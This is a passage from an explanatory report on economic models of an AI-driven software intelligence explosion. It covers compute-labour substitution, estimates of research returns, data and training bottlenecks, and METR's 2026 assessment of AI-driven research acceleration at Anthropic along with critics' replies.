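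Whitfill and Wu accepted this point for their baseline model. It also means they had underestimated how quickly useful compute was getting cheaper, and correcting for this pulls their baseline estimate of σ toward 1. In the frontier-experiment model the gain cancels out, because a better algorithm improves the lab's largest model as much as its experiments, and the experiments have to keep up with that model. A lab could avoid this for a while by holding its best model's capability fixed and using each efficiency gain to train equally good models more cheaply. This would give it a very large, cheap workforce of AI researchers, which it could later use to develop something better.

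The argument also assumes that the compute needed for experiments falls at a similar rate to the compute needed for AI labour. Experiments are mostly training, while AI labour is inference, and a method that makes one more efficient may do little for the other.

Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments at that scale. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the sceptics' view, but weaker evidence against milder versions, because the number of researchers rose over the same period. Part of the measured progress also came from older inventions that became more valuable as training runs grew, which would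 have hidden some slowdown in new discoveries.

### Smarter researchers and new methods

Economists' estimates of ρ describe what happens when a factory hires more workers of the same kind. An intelligence explosion would also make the researchers smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they suggest that researcher quality could matter in a way the manufacturing estimates leave out.

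Davidson adds that σ tends to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has too few machines for them, but over the years it can reorganise production to use them. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a lab's work in days or weeks. A lab also needs only one successful route to better AI, so if large experiments are the bottleneck on one route, researchers can switch to another that depends more on thinking.

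Davidson imagines an extreme case in which there are enough AI researchers to do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, which would replace the experiment. Davidson admits that this is impractical. On a fixed stock of chips, it would also use more compute than it saved, because running each researcher would take far more compute than the arithmetic it was doing.

### Thirteen years of uneven growth

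A reader of Davidson's essay objected to strong complementarity on historical grounds. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that began the current era of AI in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 million). Human research labour grew by only three or four orders of magnitude, or perhaps two after allowing for duplicated effort. If the two inputs were strong complements, one of them should have become almost worthless at some point.

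Strong complementarity between labour and compute has odd implications in the production function. Suppose labour and compute matter equally today, and that in 2012 labs had a thousandth of today's labour and a hundred-millionth of today's compute. At ρ = −0.4, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised research effort by only 0.6%. At ρ = −0.2 it would have raised it by 6%, and at ρ = 0 by 41%. Few people would accept the 0.6% figure. Strong complementarity also implies that labs should have spent a falling share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but that share rose.

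Davidson found this persuasive as an argument against a ρ below −0.2, but only if the input is raw compute. If the input is instead the number of near-frontier experiments, the history provides little evidence for or against a bottleneck. That number has stayed about the same or fallen a little, while labour has grown perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated effort and lower average quality. At ρ = −0.4, 1% more labour would have produced a 0.5% gain before that growth and a 0.28% gain after it. Labour would have become less useful but still worth hiring, which seems roughly realistic.

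*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* makes a related argument with imaginary companies. If a lab with the usual compute but fewer researchers and less time to think would make much less progress than a real lab, then a lab with the same compute but more numerous and much faster researchers should make correspondingly more. It would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at exactly the level labs have now.

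However, a production function with a low ceiling does not require such a sharp break. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, a lab with a tenth of today's labour would be 4.1 times slower, while one with ten times as much would be 2.4 times faster. With a hundredth of today's labour it would be 26 times slower, and with a hundred times as much only 3.9 times faster. Someone can therefore believe that a slow company would do terribly and still expect modest gains from automation. That view does require the two inputs to be roughly in balance today. There is some evidence that they are, since labs pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more chips.

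### Davidson's estimate

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply ceilings on the speed of software progress that seem too low. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed it up by a factor of less than ten, and somewhat implausible that the factor would be less than 30.

That inference depends on the equal weights in the formula. If compute's weight is two-thirds, a ceiling of 30 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 rather than −0.2. Davidson's judgement about speed is also open to dispute. In Forethought's interviews, AI researchers guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were. Much of that range lies below the speed Davidson finds implausible, though the scenario discussed in the interviews did not involve unlimited labour.

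Davidson expects that with ρ in this range, compute would not hold back the early stages of a software explosion but might well do so later. The table at the start of this section supports that only in part. With 100 times the labour, research effort rises 6-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 10-fold at ρ = 0, a modest difference. With 1,000 times the labour, it rises 10-fold and 32-fold, already a threefold gap. Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Davidson describes the essay as a rough research note and the numbers as very tentative.

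### Experiments that could measure σ

Until someone measures σ, modellers have to borrow a value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.61, taken from Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and tries values from 0 to 0.83. In the paper's model, knowing σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. But this σ describes how well one research task, or one kind of researcher, can stand in for another, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments use. The result therefore does not show whether a shortage of experiments matters.

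Cunningham and colleagues propose three ways to measure how well labour replaces experiment compute. The most direct is a randomised trial in which a lab gives its teams different amounts of labour and compute and compares their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed all three proposals among the data they wanted, and no lab appears to have published such a trial.

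Any of these tests would have to change the inputs by a large factor. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, by 41% when it is 1, and by 47% when it is 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's baseline. No manager could reliably tell these apart, so answers to the proposed survey would depend more on the weights than on σ. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise effort 2-fold, 10-fold or 35-fold for the same values of σ. Only AI labour could plausibly grow that much within an experiment.

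Some of the tools for such experiments now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which AI agents do AI research on a budget that covers generating data, training models and evaluating them. The experimenter can change the budget and keep everything else the same. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well an AI chooses experiments with a budget of 40 hours on a single H100 chip. A separate coding agent runs the experiments. Comparing good and bad choosers on the same budget would give some idea of how much compute skilled research can save, at least at this tiny scale.

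Small experiments have so far produced mixed evidence. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight research projects by OpenAI's Codex agent on much more powerful chips. The resulting papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that the agent was limited by its weakness at designing experiments, not by compute. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs of the same agents and models. This does not show that the compute caused the higher scores, since an agent that is making progress may keep going and so use more compute.

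Using AI labour as a stand-in for human labour raises a further difficulty. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so the returns to spending more on them fall quickly. In a trial, a hundred times as many agents might therefore achieve little on a fixed stock of chips because none of them can do some necessary task, rather than because they lack chips. More capable agents might achieve more on the same chips.

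## When software alone could produce an explosion

After the initial speed-up, two opposing effects determine whether automated AI research would keep accelerating on the same chips. Better software lets a lab run more or smarter AI researchers on those chips. But each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas, so further improvements become harder to find. Most attempts to compare the two effects start from a model of technological growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

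### Deriving the condition

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply, and let R be research effort. The growth rate of software is:

g = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponent β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes software grow about 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.25, each doubling of software slows its growth by 16% when research effort stays the same.

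For software to grow at a steady rate, R^λ must grow at the same rate as S^β. Each doubling of research effort then brings λ/β doublings of software. This ratio, called the returns to research (r), is 2.4 in the example. Economists can estimate r from past growth in staff and software without knowing λ and β separately.

If AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). Each improvement in software makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, while software keeps improving but more and more slowly if r is below 1.

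Fixed research compute makes the condition stricter. In a Cobb-Douglas function, research effort is R = L^a × K^(1−a), where L is labour, K is research compute and a is the weight of labour. If K stays fixed, doubling labour multiplies effort by only 2^a. The growth rate becomes proportional to S^(aλ−β), so growth accelerates only if a × r is above 1. This requires r to be above about 1.8 if a = 0.55, and above 3 if a = 1/3.

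If labour and compute are complements, research effort approaches a ceiling, as the previous section showed. Near the ceiling, more labour adds almost nothing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows whatever the value of r. A large burst of progress can still come first. If the ceiling is M times today's effort, software can improve by a factor of up to M^r before its growth rate returns to its initial level.

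| Ceiling on research effort | Largest gain if r = 1.2 | Largest gain if r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 times today's effort | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 32 times today's effort | 64-fold | about 4,100-fold |

These results assume that better software does not reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it reduced that compute as fast as it multiplied labour, the condition for an explosion would again be that r is above 1.

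### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research effort had grown. Their estimates of r range from 1 to 4, so they thought the feedback would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from computer vision, the field with the best data, and makes a series of adjustments. Its r already includes the weight of labour, so it corresponds to a × r above, and growth is explosive only if it exceeds 1.

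| Step | Estimate of r after this step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in computer vision for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer look for methods that need larger hardware | 1.7 |
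| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The second step doubles the estimate on thin evidence. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. They use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a log scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1.

The fourth step is the most disputed. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give research compute a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts the effective returns about threefold and brings them below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate by only a quarter, arguing that near-frontier experiments matter most and that labs could not run more of those even while their compute was growing. A threefold cut would have lowered their estimate from 4 to 1.3, and the next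 step would have lowered it to 0.75. Whether their central estimate allows an explosion therefore depends on which experiments matter.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden also simulated what would happen after full automation. They start with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900, but in their formula it speeds up software progress only about 15-fold, with the larger number of researchers contributing a factor of 2.8 and their faster thinking a factor of 5.5. Surveys of AI researchers suggest a 10- to 28-fold speed-up. To be conservative, Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2- to 32-fold in the simulations, with a median of 8.

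In the model, each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p measures how much research speeds up when more labour is added in parallel and has a median of 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. The table shows the results for these values if r stays constant.

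| r (including labour's weight) | Time for a 1,000-fold gain in software | Time for the next 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 months | 42 years |
| 0.8 | 146 days | 245 days |
| 1 | 114 days | 114 days |
| 1.2 | 98 days | 69 days |
| 2 | 75 days | 26 days |
| 3.6 | 64 days | 14 days |

Varying r between 0.8 and 3.6 makes only a modest difference to the first thousandfold gain, which comes mostly from the initial speed-up. It makes a much larger difference to the second.

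In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software hits its limit. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, so progress accelerates only briefly before it slows.

Davidson and Houlden drew random values for all their parameters and counted how often a given number of years' worth of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, would happen within a short time.

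| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Three years of AI progress is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. The forecasts assume that half of recent progress came from software, so with fixed chips it takes six years of software progress to match three years of AI progress. A constant eightfold speed-up would produce eight years of software progress in one year, worth four years of AI progress, without any further acceleration. The 57% probability of three years' progress in one is therefore mainly a forecast of a large burst. The 18% probability of ten years' progress in one is closer to what people usually mean by an explosion, because it requires a 20-fold average speed-up in software.

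The least certain parameter is how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning, and assume that the first fully automated AI researchers take 10²⁸ operations to train. Matching the brain would therefore make training about 10⁴ times more efficient. They guess that software could then become 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times more efficient than the brain, because AI could learn from better data and would not have the brain's physical constraints. After allowing for uncertainty about the gap between the first AI researchers and the brain, they put the total possible improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

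Part of the second step applies Chinchilla's rule of 20 training tokens per parameter to people. By that rule, the brain has far too many connections for the amount it experiences, and a better balance would save a factor of about 30,000. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), research fellow James Tillman doubts this estimate because the ideal brain it implies would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. The rule comes from language models, and nothing shows that it holds for such a different learner. A lower limit would make r fall faster and end the acceleration sooner, but it would do little to prevent the initial burst.

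### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the models so far, a smarter researcher is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the research of Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. The paper therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

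If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Under the paper's formula, even with unlimited AI labour, output can rise at most 6-fold while people still have to do half the tasks, and about 370-fold while they have to do a tenth. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. Using that labour more evenly raises output somewhat, but growth cannot keep accelerating because the amount of labour does not increase.

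An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough. For efficiency, this means each doubling of research has to at least double efficiency. The paper estimates that efficiency recently grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research doubled efficiency about 1.07 times, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The paper measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 this horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and the paper attributes 46% of the growth to software. Judging by how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

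Both conditions held in 49% of random draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. According to the paper, 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Its central estimate for efficiency is an average of four sources whose estimates differ widely. Using only the fall in the price of running open models would give returns of about 1.4, while counting only the gains that do not depend on scale would give about 0.1.

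The model leaves out experiments, so its returns do not account for a shortage of research compute. With a labour weight of 0.55, for example, returns of 1.07 would fall to 0.59. On the other hand, the model assumes that people always keep some tasks, and it counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as an efficiency gain. Davidson and Houlden assume full automation, which removes the human bottleneck, so their model is more relevant to what happens after the last of these tasks is automated.

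### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when software alone could produce an explosion, without assuming full automation. Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find the next ones. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps in finding better ones. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating on its own if a 1% improvement raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1% through the two loops combined. If it raises the rate by 0.5% through the first loop and 0.4% through the second, the total is 0.9%, so progress gradually slows unless something else speeds it up.

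The second loop can weaken as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues list five possible bottlenecks: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, training compute and data. It can also weaken because AI helps with only some kinds of research. If two processes each use half of a lab's training compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the lab's overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and think AI will probably cause some.

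They also roughly estimated the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their figures, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive by spring 2026. Even if that is true and Claude gave them no gain in February 2025, the increase is only about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold gain.

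The futurist Ramez Naam, known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own figures put the loop at more than half the required strength.

One plausible reason for the difference is that making engineers more productive raises the productivity of research as a whole by less. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point on the index. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger. If the true gain for engineers is twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the loop would have to be nearly 11 times stronger. Naam's range is therefore reasonable for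 AI that only assists people while experiments still need most of the budget.

It is less informative about AI that replaces them. Both calculations average over a period when AI went from barely useful to very useful for research. If its effect had risen steadily from zero to 18% a point, the average would still be 9%, but the latest models would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

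Naam also argues that ideas are getting harder to find and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Both are true, but β already accounts for them. An explosion depends on whether AI can supply research effort as fast as the need for it grows. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September. OpenAI's loss record showed a sign of it two months later, although the company's backlog of pretraining research could explain that. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the conclusion.

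### Training time

The equations above assume that improvements feed back into research continuously. In reality, a lab has to train each new model before using it, which takes about three months for a leading model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of one cycle of improvement the "generation time" and shows that it changes what kind of explosion is possible.

When r is above 1, software in the equations reaches infinity at a finite date, so the equations can describe its path only until some limit intervenes. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can occur before any given date, and software cannot reach infinity however much each one improves on the last. It could do so only if the generations kept getting shorter fast enough. For example, if the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on,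 infinitely many would fit into four years.

Growth could be very fast even with a minimum generation time. With four generations a year, each would have to increase effective compute 5.6-fold for a thousandfold gain in the year. Labs recently achieved about a 1.8-fold increase in three months from chips and software together. If each generation improved by a larger factor than the last, growth would still be faster than exponential.

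A lab could also use some of its software gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden model this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical explosive case, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles. Using one more doubling to halve training time raises that to about six. This requirement slowed the acceleration slightly but barely changed their results. The reply works only while training can keep getting shorter, which it cannot do forever.

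### Data

AI models learn from enormous amounts of data, and a software explosion would need models that go beyond what people have written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers several versions of the objection that there would be too little data for this, and concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

The objection about the quantity of data is the easiest to answer. Better algorithms get the same capability from less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.

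Data quality is a harder problem. Labs have improved their data partly by filtering text and by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has no one left to copy and has to produce better examples itself. Forethought replies that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and that AI can think for longer to produce a better demonstration.

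AI may also be worse at first at using methods it invents than at using existing ones. It learned today's techniques from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If it invents a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist. AI could write this material itself, but that would take compute and time.

Forethought argues that such problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. If three successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, a 50% delay makes them 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the length of an explosion. This argument depends on the proportion staying the same. If good data became harder to produce the further AI moved beyond human ability, the proportional delay would grow at each step, which would act like a higher β and could bring r below 1.

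Forethought is more worried about methods that work well only in larger training runs. If holding training compute fixed halved the rate at which algorithms improve, r would also halve, which could well prevent an explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many such methods because they expected training runs to grow. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university labs already do.

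A lack of data could also confine the explosion to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the economy. Forethought expects the gap between these tasks and others to close quickly, because a good method of learning usually works in many fields even when a trained model does not. For example, AlphaZero's learning method produced expert players of both chess and Go, although a program trained on chess plays Go badly. An AI with a good learning method would still need examples to learn a new job. Recording 1,000 workers for four months would provide about 300 years of experience, but their employers might refuse to share the recordings.

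### If chips must grow too

Even if r is too low for an explosion on fixed chips, automated research would make each additional chip more valuable. With research fully automated, more chips allow both more AI researchers and more experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas model, software eventually grows r/(1 − a × r) times as fast as the stock of chips. If r is 1.2 and a is 0.55, a × r is only 0.66, so progress on fixed chips would gradually die away. But if the stock of chips doubled every year, software would double about 3.5 times a year, a gain of more than 11-fold.

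Chips can also become part of the feedback. In a larger version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let more capable AI raise a company's revenue, or the whole economy's output, which pays for more compute and data. Whether progress accelerates then depends on the combined strength of the software and economic loops. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops added 0.5, progress would accelerate, though neither would be enough alone.

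Davidson and colleagues conclude that if software progress stalled, better chips could still produce an explosion, either alone or together with more factories. It would probably start more gradually than a software explosion but could become very fast. They estimate that each feedback loop could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. For software, Davidson and Houlden later allowed only 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

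## What sped up AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct test so far of how much AI speeds up AI research. The models in the previous section rest on assumptions about how a lab's progress responds to automation, while METR's staff could examine a lab where automation had begun. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR thought AI was the main reason. Later that month, a critic argued that much of the speedup was due to research compute.

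### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic supplied scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before its public release. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

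Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Those are the figures an outsider would most need to separate the effect of faster researchers from that of more experiments. Anthropic said it removed them because they could help other developers go faster. Publishing them might not have settled the question, since METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

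*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. METR still needs the companies' goodwill to get access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that goodwill. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

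### How much faster

METR's public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1- to 2.9-fold |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4-fold |

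The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, which matter at least as much. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

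METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the main estimate could still be right. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes any later growth look faster.

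Data from unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits when the newer internal models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

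METR's judgement also drew on the redacted evidence. Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can clearly grade the result. METR was unsure how far it carries over to other work.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2, and that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

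To meet that threshold under Anthropic's policy, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

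AI was still mostly helping people with their research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further within a year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

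If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. METR found no faster growth in training compute, so better algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. If each source supplied half of earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total rate to double, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

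Cotra gives labour and research compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour if research compute stays on its earlier path. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast then requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the lab needs more and more labour to keep its new pace. Suppose algorithms used to become three times more efficient each year and have now improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. They are then 2.3 times as efficient as they would have been at the old pace. With a β of 0.25, the example value from the previous section, the next improvements take 23% more research effort, which requires 51% more labour under the square-root rule. This raises the required increase in labour from 6.3-fold to 9.4-fold, close to Cotra's rough figure of tenfold.

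Cotra imagines researchers who do everything ten times faster, as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which Cotra thinks fits the calculation surprisingly well. Cotra also extrapolates from the acceleration to superintelligence, but even the tenfold figure holds only if research compute grew no faster than before.

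### Faster researchers need more chips

Karthik Tadepalli's reply of 28 November disputes that condition. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and Tadepalli argues that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

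algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means the number of researchers multiplied by how much faster AI makes them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold speed-up to mean that Anthropic would be equally well off if its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

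With these exponents, a 2.5-fold speed-up of algorithmic progress requires 5.3 times the labour if research compute stays on its previous trend, because 5.3^0.55 is 2.5. If research compute and labour grow by the same factor, each needs to grow only 2.5-fold. Cotra and Tadepalli can therefore start from the same acceleration and reach very different conclusions about how much AI helps researchers.

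The formula also shows why a lab would want to increase both. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, an extra chip for experiments adds 1.66 times as much progress as before (2.5^0.55). If the price of chips and the value of progress haven't changed, the lab should keep adding chips until research compute has also grown 2.5-fold, when an extra chip again adds only as much progress as it originally did.

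Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and research compute for 45%, measured in logarithms because the two multiply. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI, which gives 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to research compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to add research compute, so one could credit AI with the effects of the added compute as well as its own. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have done so. But this would overstate how much AI alone would help a lab that cannot get more chips. If that lab's researchers became 2.5 times as productive, its algorithmic progress would speed up only 1.66-fold. A software intelligence explosion on a fixed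 stock of chips would face the same limit, at least until better algorithms reduced the compute that experiments need.

METR's statement about bottlenecks is also ambiguous. METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next 12 months. Tadepalli agrees, reasoning that Anthropic can give research more compute. If that is the reason, the statement is little evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

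### What another chip costs

Tadepalli's split assumes that each additional chip costs Anthropic as much as the last, which Tadepalli accepts is probably false. A lab gets more research compute by buying it or by taking it from training and customers, and both become more expensive the more compute it adds.

The table shows how rising costs would change the result for a 2.5-fold speed-up of algorithmic progress. It uses Greenblatt's exponents and assumes the lab adds research compute until another chip is no longer worth its cost. The last column also assumes, as in Tadepalli's split, that other factors caused 20% of the acceleration.

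| Rise in the cost of another chip when research compute doubles | Labour | Research compute | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8-fold | 2.1-fold | 62% | 50% |
| 50% | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 150% | 3.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 81% | 64% |
| Too high to add any | 5.3-fold | No change | 100% | 80% |

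According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of another chip rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. That corresponds to the 150% row and to the share of the joint effect. The calculation assumes that hiring and everything else outside the formula contributed nothing. If other factors caused 20%, Anthropic would have to have added no research compute for AI's share to reach 80%.

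Tadepalli's own conclusion is also sensitive to costs. In this calculation, AI's share stays below half only if the cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. A larger rise seems likely, because chip rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic was already limiting how much customers could use its models, so taking more chips away from customers would have reduced revenue.

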